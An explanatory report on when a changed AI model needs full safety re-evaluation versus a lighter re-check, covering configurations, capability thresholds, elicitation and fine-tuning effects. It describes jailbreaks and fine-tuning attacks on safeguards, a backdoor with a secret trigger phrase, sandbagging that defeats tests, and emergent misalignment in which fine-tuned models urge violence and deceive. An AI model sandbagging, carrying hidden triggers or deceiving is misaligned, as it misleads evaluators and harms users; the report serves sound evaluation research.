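# Full evaluation or lighter re-check: how to test an AI model after it has been changed

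## What is tested, and what can change afterwards

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model to find out, for example, how well it writes software or whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Companies that build the most capable models run evaluations before release, and government institutes and independent testing groups often run their own in the last weeks before a launch. For the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, many developers have tied decisions to the results, so that a worrying result leads to stronger protections or a delay.

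Developers keep changing a model after testing it. They train it further, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to a web browser or build it into a product that lets it work alone for hours. Customers make some of the same changes. The test results then come from a system that differs from the one people are using, and the developer has to decide whether to repeat the full evaluation or run a smaller test to check whether the old results still hold.

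### A result belongs to a configuration

Testers evaluate a whole system, called a configuration, which consists of the model's weights, system prompt, scaffold, tools, thinking budget and safeguards. Changing any of these makes a new configuration, even if the model's name stays the same. People usually quote evaluation results under the model's name, which doesn't specify the configuration tested.

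For example, a chain of garden centres might put an assistant on its website to answer questions about pruning, pests and late deliveries. The chain rents the model from a large developer and builds the rest itself. It can change any one of the six parts without changing the others.

| Part | What it is | A change to that part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets, which determine how the model turns input into output | The chain fine-tunes the model (trains it further, which alters the weights) on ten thousand old letters between staff and customers |
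| System prompt | Instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | A new line asks the assistant to recommend the chain's own brands |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes, retry and work in several steps; also called a harness | New software cuts a long question into pieces, sends each piece to the model separately and merges the answers |
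| Tools | Other programs that the model can operate | The assistant gains access to the order database and can issue refunds |
| Thinking budget | How much reasoning the model may do before it answers | The chain halves it to save money |
| Safeguards | Measures that stop people from misusing a capability, such as training the model to refuse, or a classifier (a second program that screens its answers) | The chain switches off a filter on questions about mixing pesticides, because it also blocked harmless ones |

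The table simplifies what happens in practice. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the fine-tuning in the first row could unintentionally weaken a safeguard. Hosting companies may also run the same model with a different limit on input length or with less precise arithmetic, and its abilities can differ materially as a result, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. The guide therefore recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and every relevant setting.

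A case from the spring of 2026 shows that a model's performance can change even when its weights do not. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that the Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March, the company lowered the default thinking effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a fix meant to reduce computing costs, but a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from that line, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the same models,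 was unaffected. The changes made Claude Code forgetful and clumsy, which is a quality problem and far from a severe risk. But they meant that in mid-April, how well Opus 4.6 programmed depended on whether it was used through Claude Code or the API.

Safety scores change in the same way, though less predictably. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first by asking them directly and then through three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds shifted the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a task among separate copies of the model and merges the results, much like the garden centre's new software. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, but its effect varied by model. On identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce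 lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points.

Part of the reason is the test itself. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question into parts, most of them lost the answer options, so the models were answering a different kind of question. Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to free answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, even without a scaffold. A changed score under a new scaffold can therefore mean that the model behaves differently or that the scaffold has altered the question. Either way, the old score is a poor guide to the new configuration. These benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so there is little basis for applying the exact numbers to tests of weapons knowledge.

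One model name can cover several configurations, and European rules already allow for this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its glossary, one "model" can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. Wherever the Code compares two models, the comparison is between two single versions.

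### Capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards

Evaluations measure three things, and a change to a model can affect one without affecting the others. Capability is what the model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it isn't pushed either way, including whether it flatters, deceives, or takes shortcuts its user would object to. Safeguard robustness is how well the model's safeguards hold when somebody tries to get past them.

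The garden-centre assistant shows that these can change separately. When the chain switches off the pesticide filter, it removes a barrier but doesn't change the model's knowledge of chemistry or its inclination to answer. The line about own brands adds no ability, but it may make the assistant's advice less honest. The refund tool does add an ability, since the assistant can now move money, but it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The European Commission's list of risk sources puts access to tools under a separate heading, "affordances", along with the available computing power and the degree of human oversight.

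A test can therefore find no problem because it measured the wrong thing. For example, a chemistry exam would show no difference after the chain removed its filter.

The three also interfere with one another's measurement. A model that refuses to answer a question about toxins scores nothing on it, and a careless evaluator will mistake the refusal for ignorance. If the developer later fine-tunes the model and it refuses less, its "capability" score rises although it has learned nothing. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do therefore often test a version with its safeguards turned off, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to state whether the safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. A later change to the safeguards doesn't invalidate a score from a version without them, but it may invalidate a score from the public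 version.

The distinction matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such arguments about misuse. The first is an inability argument, in which tests show that the model lacks the capability to cause severe harm and so needs no special protection. The second applies to a model that has the capability, and uses red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as a criminal would, to show that the protections suffice. A powerful new tool can invalidate the inability argument even if the model refuses requests as reliably as before. The safeguards argument can fail without any gain in capability, for example when a rewritten prompt makes the model more compliant. A developer therefore has to know which argument the original release rested on before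 choosing a test.

### Elicitation and capability thresholds

A model may fail a task only because the prompt was poor. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or extra computing power to bring out the most a model can do. For severe risks, that maximum is what matters, because a determined attacker will make the effort too.

This work is slow and experimental. Evaluators adjust one thing, look at the results, read the transcripts and adjust again, and a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report results for, the score overstates the model's ability, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests holding back roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final run.

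The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), in summarising what the European code expects, includes computing power at the time of use, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering among its examples of elicitation methods. Developers change nearly the same things after release, so an evaluation with strong elicitation has in effect tested some of the later changes in advance. Suppose the evaluators gave a model a good web browser and a generous thinking budget, and it still could not plan an attack. If a product adds a more modest browser a month later, there is some reason to think the old result covers it. A scaffold better than any the evaluators had, or fine-tuning on data they never saw, falls outside what they tested. But evaluators rarely know how close they came to a model's true best, and a combination of changes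 that each look modest may increase its capabilities more than any single change they tried.

Developers need a standard for deciding when a measured ability calls for action. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a group that also tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology has typical wording. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with only basic technical training) to create a known biological or chemical threat.

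That sentence describes an event in the world, which no benchmark measures directly. Shah and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to map the threshold to a concrete score on a set of test tasks. The distance between a model's highest plausible score and the threshold is its margin. The mapping involves a good deal of judgement, and any error in it makes the margin wrong too. Still, the margin is the quantity to check after a change, because a modest gain in ability may take a model over the threshold if it was already close but makes little difference if it was far below.

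### The choice after a change

A full evaluation assesses a configuration against every relevant risk, using strong elicitation and expert judgement, and ends in an absolute verdict on whether the system is acceptable. A re-check is a smaller, mostly automated test that compares a changed configuration with the last one the developer fully evaluated, called the reference model here. The European Commission's code makes a similar distinction between "lighter-touch" evaluations along the way and a full risk assessment at certain moments.

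A lighter re-check is worth considering only because a full evaluation takes time and money. The automated part is fairly cheap, though. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it act by itself) through a selection of eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Some benchmarks cost more: in *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over a set of programming tasks with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Such sums are a burden for a university group that wants to test dozens of configurations, but minor for a large developer. Running time is also falling. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that shared testing software cut it from weeks to hours.

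Experts and calendar time are scarcer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists some testing periods, though miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked it. METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, whereas the European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most such work. Apollo Research, another testing group, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. These are outside evaluators working on a new model, which is when a developer has most reason to give them time.

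Updates arrive much faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after its predecessor, and Claude Code alone went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days to 20 April. Fifteen three-week evaluations, run one after another, would take most of a year. Most of those versions presumably changed nothing that a safety evaluator would care about, but the fix of 26 March also looked like that kind of change.

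The stakes on the two sides are unequal. An unnecessary full evaluation wastes money and some weeks of skilled work, while a dangerous change that slips through could contribute to harm that nobody can reverse. A simple inequality captures the choice. Let C be the cost of a full evaluation, delay included, let H be the harm if a dangerous configuration ships, and let p be the chance that a full evaluation would reveal a danger that the re-check misses. The full evaluation is worth running when

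p × H > C.

If C is $1 million and H is $1 billion, both invented figures, the break-even value of p is one in a thousand. A developer would have to be very confident in its re-check to skip the full evaluation.

Running the full evaluation after every change has drawbacks even when H is large. Few experts can do the testing, and three weeks spent on a reworded greeting are three weeks they can't spend on a change that needs more scrutiny. Some updates also repair a weakness, such as a newly discovered way around the safeguards, and users stay exposed while the repair waits for testing. The developer needs an honest estimate of p for each particular change, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a halved thinking budget as for a fine-tune on ten thousand letters.

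## What a full evaluation and a re-check can each establish

A full evaluation supports the claim that a configuration stays below the capability threshold, even under strong elicitation. A re-check supports the claim that the changed configuration scores at most a certain number of points above the reference model on the measures the developer ran. This comparison doesn't show that the changed model is below the threshold, because if the reference model was already dangerous, a changed version with the same scores can be just as dangerous.

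When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it made the absolute claim that neither reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, had reached that conclusion after reviewing the test results. If OpenAI had then fine-tuned o3, it could have repeated the whole evaluation to get a verdict on the new version. Or it could have measured how far the new version differed from the old one and argued that the difference was too small to matter. The second approach takes less work, but it is valid only under certain conditions.

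### What makes an evaluation full

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's code describes the model evaluations a developer must carry out in a full risk assessment. The lighter tests the code requires along the way need not meet the same standards.

The appendix starts with scientific rigour. An evaluation needs internal validity, which means that the score reflects what the evaluators set out to measure and not, say, a bug in the test software. It also needs external validity, which means that the finding holds outside the test. Other people must also be able to reproduce the evaluation. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates a failure of external validity with a dog that scores nothing on a written intelligence test because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

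The code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and they must test it the way people will use it, including with the scaffolds and tools that the developer plans to add or that similar models already have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (performing worse on purpose because it is being tested).

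Evaluators test safeguards separately, by attacking them. They use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, which are attempts to remove the refusals through further training. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly evaluators have to test it. They also have to consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later.

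The rest of the appendix covers people and resources. The evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger, which members can show with a doctorate, three years' work in the field or a widely used evaluation method they developed. The team needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal workings. It should have at least 20 business days for most methods. It also needs engineers to look for bugs and refusals that might have lowered the scores. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model is similar enough to one already judged safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must treat the missing outside check as an extra source of uncertainty.

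A re-check can reuse the tasks and scoring software from the full evaluation. It usually leaves out the parts that give a developer reason to believe a low score means low ability: weeks of adjusting prompts, new attacks on safeguards, expert reading of transcripts and an outside team.

### Automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead divides the work into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached the capability threshold. Deep dives gather evidence on whether the automated results are right, and can include attacks by human experts, studies in a biology laboratory and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains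 that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needs tests that can keep up.

Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not, or needs a deep dive. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI can therefore reach an absolute verdict on a new model without a new deep dive.

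So an automated test isn't necessarily a re-check, because a scalable evaluation compares a model with a fixed level, while a re-check compares it with the reference model. A developer can use the same tasks for both, but an absolute verdict needs separate evidence that the fixed level is set correctly. The framework mentions periodic deep dives for this. A passing score is weaker evidence if the last deep dive was several model generations ago. The details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

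Proxies are also better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing bacteria probably can't guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all may still fail when an experiment goes wrong and the novice describes the problem badly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, recognises that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because the company could not rule this out. Once the reference model does well on a test that can only rule a danger out, a re-check built on that test can't show whether a later version is safe.

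### When the old verdict carries over

A developer can combine an old absolute verdict with a new claim of difference. Let T be the capability threshold, expressed as a score on a set of tasks. Let U be the highest score that the reference model could plausibly reach, and let D be the largest plausible increase caused by the change. If the reference model can't exceed U and the change can't add more than D, the changed model can't exceed U + D. The old verdict carries over if

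U + D < T,

and if the tasks still track the danger after the change.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. The full evaluation put the reference model's upper bound at 42%, and a re-check of a fine-tuned version shows that fine-tuning added at most 8 points. The fine-tuned version can then score at most 50%, which is still below the threshold, so the verdict holds.

Suppose instead that the old upper bound was 55%. The same fine-tuning and re-check now give an upper bound of 63%, so the verdict no longer carries over. The new model could still be under the threshold, since its true score could be 50%, but the re-check can't settle the question. The developer could run a larger re-check, which might prove that the increase was below 5 points, or a new full evaluation. A developer can't tell from the re-check alone whether the old verdict carries over, because the re-check gave 8 points in both examples.

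The old upper bound is the hardest number to get right. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better prompts and scaffolds. To get an upper bound, evaluators have to add a margin to the best score they saw. If that score was 33%, they might add 4 points because they used a limited number of tasks and 5 more for techniques that people may discover later, which gives the 42% in the example. Evaluators can calculate the 4 points statistically, but the 5 are a matter of judgement. If a new scaffold later raises the reference model's score to 48%, the bound was too low, and every later verdict that relied on it was wrong.

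The re-check has its own elicitation problem. If a team reuses prompts it tuned for the reference model, it may elicit less of the changed model's capability and so underestimate the increase. A fair comparison requires some elicitation work on the changed model too, which makes the re-check slower and more expensive.

If each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10%. Uncertainty also builds up over successive updates if a developer compares each version only with the one before it. If each comparison shows an increase of at most 8 points, a bound that starts at 42% rises to 50%, then 58%, then 66%, and the third update fails even if none of the updates changed anything. Comparing every version with the last fully evaluated configuration avoids this. The third version might be at most 10 points above that configuration,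 which would put its bound at 52%.

### When a score stops tracking the danger

Even if the increase in a model's abilities is calculated correctly, the conclusion can be wrong because the tasks no longer measure what matters. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. They test both whether a model gives useful information and whether it can work directly with tools, such as by ordering ingredients online. Suppose a developer gives its model a purchasing tool and then re-checks it using only written questions about laboratory problems. The answers will be about as good as before, so the measured increase will be close to zero, even though the model has become more useful for acquiring materials, which the re-check didn't test.

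An average can hide a change even when the test includes the right tasks. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example of 100 tasks in which 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20, so the average change is zero even though every score has moved. Reynolds therefore also reports the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, which is 0.20 here. If the 50 improved tasks were the difficult steps in making a weapon and the other 50 were general chemistry, a re-check that reported only the average change would miss a serious change.

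This cancelling also occurs in real results. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average score was less than 0.7 percentage points, while the median movement on individual questions was almost 7 points. The pairings shared models and questions, so they are far from 32 independent experiments, and adding text is a different kind of change from fine-tuning. Still, the results show that a steady average is poor evidence that a model's answers have stayed the same.

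A proxy score also has to be converted to the threshold's measure before anyone subtracts it from a margin. In the worked example, the 8 points were on the same scale as the 60% threshold, but a re-check may be a multiple-choice quiz while the threshold refers to success in long practical tasks. As Reynolds points out, putting two measures on a scale from zero to one doesn't make a tenth of a point on one equal to a tenth on the other. Suppose that, among earlier models, each extra point on the quiz went with up to 2.5 extra points on the practical tasks. The 8 points could then mean as much as 20 on the practical tasks. That would put the score as high as 42 + 20 = 62%, which is over the threshold, so the verdict fails even though it seemed to have 10 points to spare.

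The translation from quiz scores to practical skill may not hold for the changed model either. In Reynolds's example from legal research, one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write drafts with fewer defects, and another finds that reviewing lawyers catch 90% of the defects. A prediction of the remaining defects that combines these results could be wrong, because the high-scoring systems might mostly leave out relevant cases, which is hard to notice, while the weaker ones invent cases that any reviewer would spot. The lawyers would then catch fewer than 90% of the best systems' errors, even though both studies were correct. Similarly, the link between quiz scores and practical skill comes from earlier models, and fine-tuning can break it. For example, a model trained on old quiz questions would gain points without becoming more dangerous, while one trained on laboratory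 notebooks might become more dangerous but gain few points.

### How much of an old evaluation survives a change

Researchers disagree about whether a developer may rely on old evidence after training a model further. Burden describes a familiar cycle in which testers attack a model and find faults, the developer corrects them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (fine-tuning that uses people's ratings of the answers), and a new round of testing usually finds new faults. Nobody can predict what else this training changes, so Burden argues that the result is in effect a "brand new black box" and that the evaluation must start again. Burden cites research from 2022 in which this kind of training lowered scores on certain benchmarks, with no obvious way to tell in advance which ones. The passage mainly criticizes this laborious routine, and Burden wants evaluators to measure underlying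 abilities well enough to predict how a system will behave on new tasks.

Reynolds calls for less retesting. Each step in an argument that a system is safe to use depends on the system tested, the kinds of cases, the working conditions, the outcome measured and the period. After an update, the developer has to re-examine only the steps that the update affects. It can keep its task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts. But Reynolds requires new evidence for claims about a model's outputs whenever the tested version changes materially.

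That requirement brings the two positions closer than they first appear. In a hypothetical study by Reynolds, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests of one type and finds one defective memo after lawyers have reviewed them. That result is good enough to meet the firm's 3% limit, but Reynolds leaves the question of a later model unresolved because nobody has tested it. Both authors therefore want new measurements for a fine-tuned model, though they differ on how many the developer needs and what it can keep from earlier testing.

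Burden's argument doesn't establish that a fine-tuned model needs a full evaluation. The model's behaviour is unknown until someone tests it, but a re-check is also a test and can reveal some of that behaviour. The case for a full evaluation also requires the claim that fine-tuning may cause changes a small test would miss. This is a real concern for propensity, since a model can misbehave in countless situations. It is a weaker concern for a capability far below the threshold, because a re-check would miss the change only if a small fine-tune produced a large gain in skill and left every related task unaffected. The 2022 benchmark results don't settle this, because they show models getting worse at some tasks, and a finding that a model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability becomes wrong only if the model gets better.

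Reynolds's rule has a different weakness, which is that someone has to know which links a change affects. Anthropic's engineers meant their fix of 26 March to reduce computing costs, but it made Claude Code forgetful. Fine-tuning for a friendlier tone might likewise weaken refusals. A developer that judges a change by its purpose will overlook such side effects. The word "materially" is also a problem, because the developer is often trying to find out whether a change was material. Reynolds accepts that a list of possible problems can be incomplete, and notes that nobody has yet tested the method against what happens to real systems after release.

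Still, Reynolds's rule is the better guide to what a developer can keep. A developer would gain nothing by discarding sound tasks and scoring rules after every update. Similarly, the European Commission's code does not require developers to duplicate parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate. Burden's warning matters most when the weights have changed. The developer then needs some new measurements for every claim the release depends on, including claims about abilities and safeguards that the training was not supposed to affect.

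OpenAI's framework allows more reuse of earlier results. If OpenAI has found that a model does not cross the High threshold, versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The rule depends on the earlier verdict and doesn't mention how far below the threshold the model was. In the worked example, the reference models at 42% and 55% were both below the threshold, so the rule would treat their fine-tuned versions alike, although an 8-point increase might take only the second over. OpenAI would have to count 8 points as significant for the second model but not the first, which it can do only if it keeps track of each model's margin.

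Safeguards are harder to re-check than capabilities. A developer can store the attacks that failed against the reference model and run them again on the changed one. If one now succeeds, the safeguard has become weaker. If they all fail, the change may still have made the model vulnerable to an attack that nobody had reason to try before. Developers have no obvious equivalent of the 18-point margin to allow for that possibility. When a release depends on its safeguards, someone skilled at inventing attacks therefore needs to try new ones after a change to the weights.

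### What neither kind of check can show

Neither kind of check can prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Burden points out that when skilled red-teamers find nothing, there may still be something to find. A full evaluation is less likely to miss an ability, but a better scaffold can make its result out of date even if the developer never changes the model again. Repeating the old tests would not show that the result is out of date.

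Sandbagging can also undermine both kinds of test. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true capability. A re-check is especially vulnerable because it measures only the difference between two scores, which will be zero if the reference model and its successor both sandbag on the same ability.

Test results also don't show what people will do with a system. Burden notes that the skills needed to attack a computer network can also be used to defend one. Customers add tools, data and human reviewers that the developer never sees. Reynolds concludes that neither the developer nor the customer can check the whole chain alone, and that customers need to be told when the underlying model changes.

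Tests will also usually miss very rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of catching it, but a product with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases. The Commission's code therefore requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release. Reynolds warns against substituting monitoring for testing before release, since monitoring may find a failure only after it has hurt someone.

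## How far fine-tuning can move a model

Fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities, propensities and refusals together, because all three depend on the same weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example answers and adjusts the weights until it produces similar ones. The garden-centre chain would probably choose this method, since it has ten thousand letters to use as examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high scores. A developer can adjust every weight, or freeze them all and train a small add-on, a method called LoRA that takes less computing power.

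Most published experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and few of these models are among today's strongest. The measured effects range from almost nothing to a near-total loss of refusals, and the amount of training poorly predicts how large the effect will be.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two now-obsolete models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

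| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. A fine-tune that small would fall below any threshold based on computing power, such as the European threshold for modified models, which is one third of the original model's training compute.

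The damage from harmless data was uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than requests in other categories, in both models and with every dataset. A re-check that drew its questions only from the other categories would have underestimated the damage. Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only partly. With 250 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

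Newer models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after it was fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Two other versions of the model, which had refused every such request before the fine-tuning, complied with 85.7% and 59.6% afterwards. Two useful skills that the models had acquired declined much less. A developer who re-checked only those skills would have seen a slight loss of quality and probably released the model.

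Fine-tuning a model for a respectable profession such as medicine can still make it less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, a medical fine-tune of the open model Qwen3-8B scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for the original. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-weight version. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports mixed results. The medical model UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

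The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about a fine-tune's effects can also depend on which benchmark and automated judge the testers choose. A single published percentage is therefore a weak predictor of the effect on another developer's model. A developer also can't assume that a new fine-tune will behave like one it has already tested just because both were fine-tuned in nearly the same way.

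Testing can also miss deliberately hidden damage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When the requests included a secret trigger phrase, the rate was 63.3%. A company that lets strangers upload training data has reason to worry about this, though a developer that fine-tunes on its own letters has little.

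### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to people who didn't ask for anything harmful. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model answered questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and advocating the eradication of humanity.

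Later experiments produced emergent misalignment with other kinds of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside their training subject, with eight answers to each question. The model trained on medicine gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5%, and the one trained on sports 27.3%. Data that isn't malicious can also cause misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological preferences, and an automated judge classed 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned.

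A re-check built around refusals would probably miss all this. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and reproduced the misalignment on eight innocent questions. A standard jailbreak benchmark showed no strong sign of a problem, because the fine-tune had left the model's handling of openly harmful requests largely unchanged. The garden-centre chain's new assistant could likewise withstand a replay of every stored attack and still give customers dangerous advice about weedkiller.

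Those eight innocent questions come from Betley and colleagues' original study, and many researchers still use them as the whole test. Domingues and colleagues checked how much they miss. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned versions, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the training subject. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

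shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 77% afterwards, the shift is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, or 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.425. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time after fine-tuning.

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Despite its low average, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 in deception.

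The usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 104 versions, but they were a poor guide to which kinds of behaviour had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned versions with identical scores on the eight questions, and in 68% of these pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, the original cause of concern, scored an average of zero on the eight questions, yet discrimination had shifted by 0.18. One mathematics dataset also produced a score of zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

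The study has limits. AI judges graded the answers, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so another run might come out differently. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so part of its large shift may be due to it getting worse at answering.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads like this. Some think it strengthens an unpleasant persona the model had already picked up from human writing. Others point to the intent that the training data implies, as when someone hands over insecure code without a warning, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each account rests on different models, data and code, which makes the accounts hard to test against each other. Without an agreed explanation, a developer can't use the subject of its training data to work out which other subjects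 to re-check.

Repairs need as much care as the original change. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to fix the misaligned model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved again in particular contexts. A developer that fixes a bad fine-tune and repeats only the test that exposed it may therefore wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

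### What predicts a small change

Many fine-tunes change a model little. Domingues and colleagues trained control versions for 12 of their 13 datasets, using the same prompts and settings but answers chosen to be aligned, and the average shift was close to zero. Qi and colleagues found that harmless data did real damage, but they retrained every weight of Llama-2, an older model, on general-purpose data. The controls used newer models, mostly LoRA-sized adjustments, and aligned answers. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these protected the control models.

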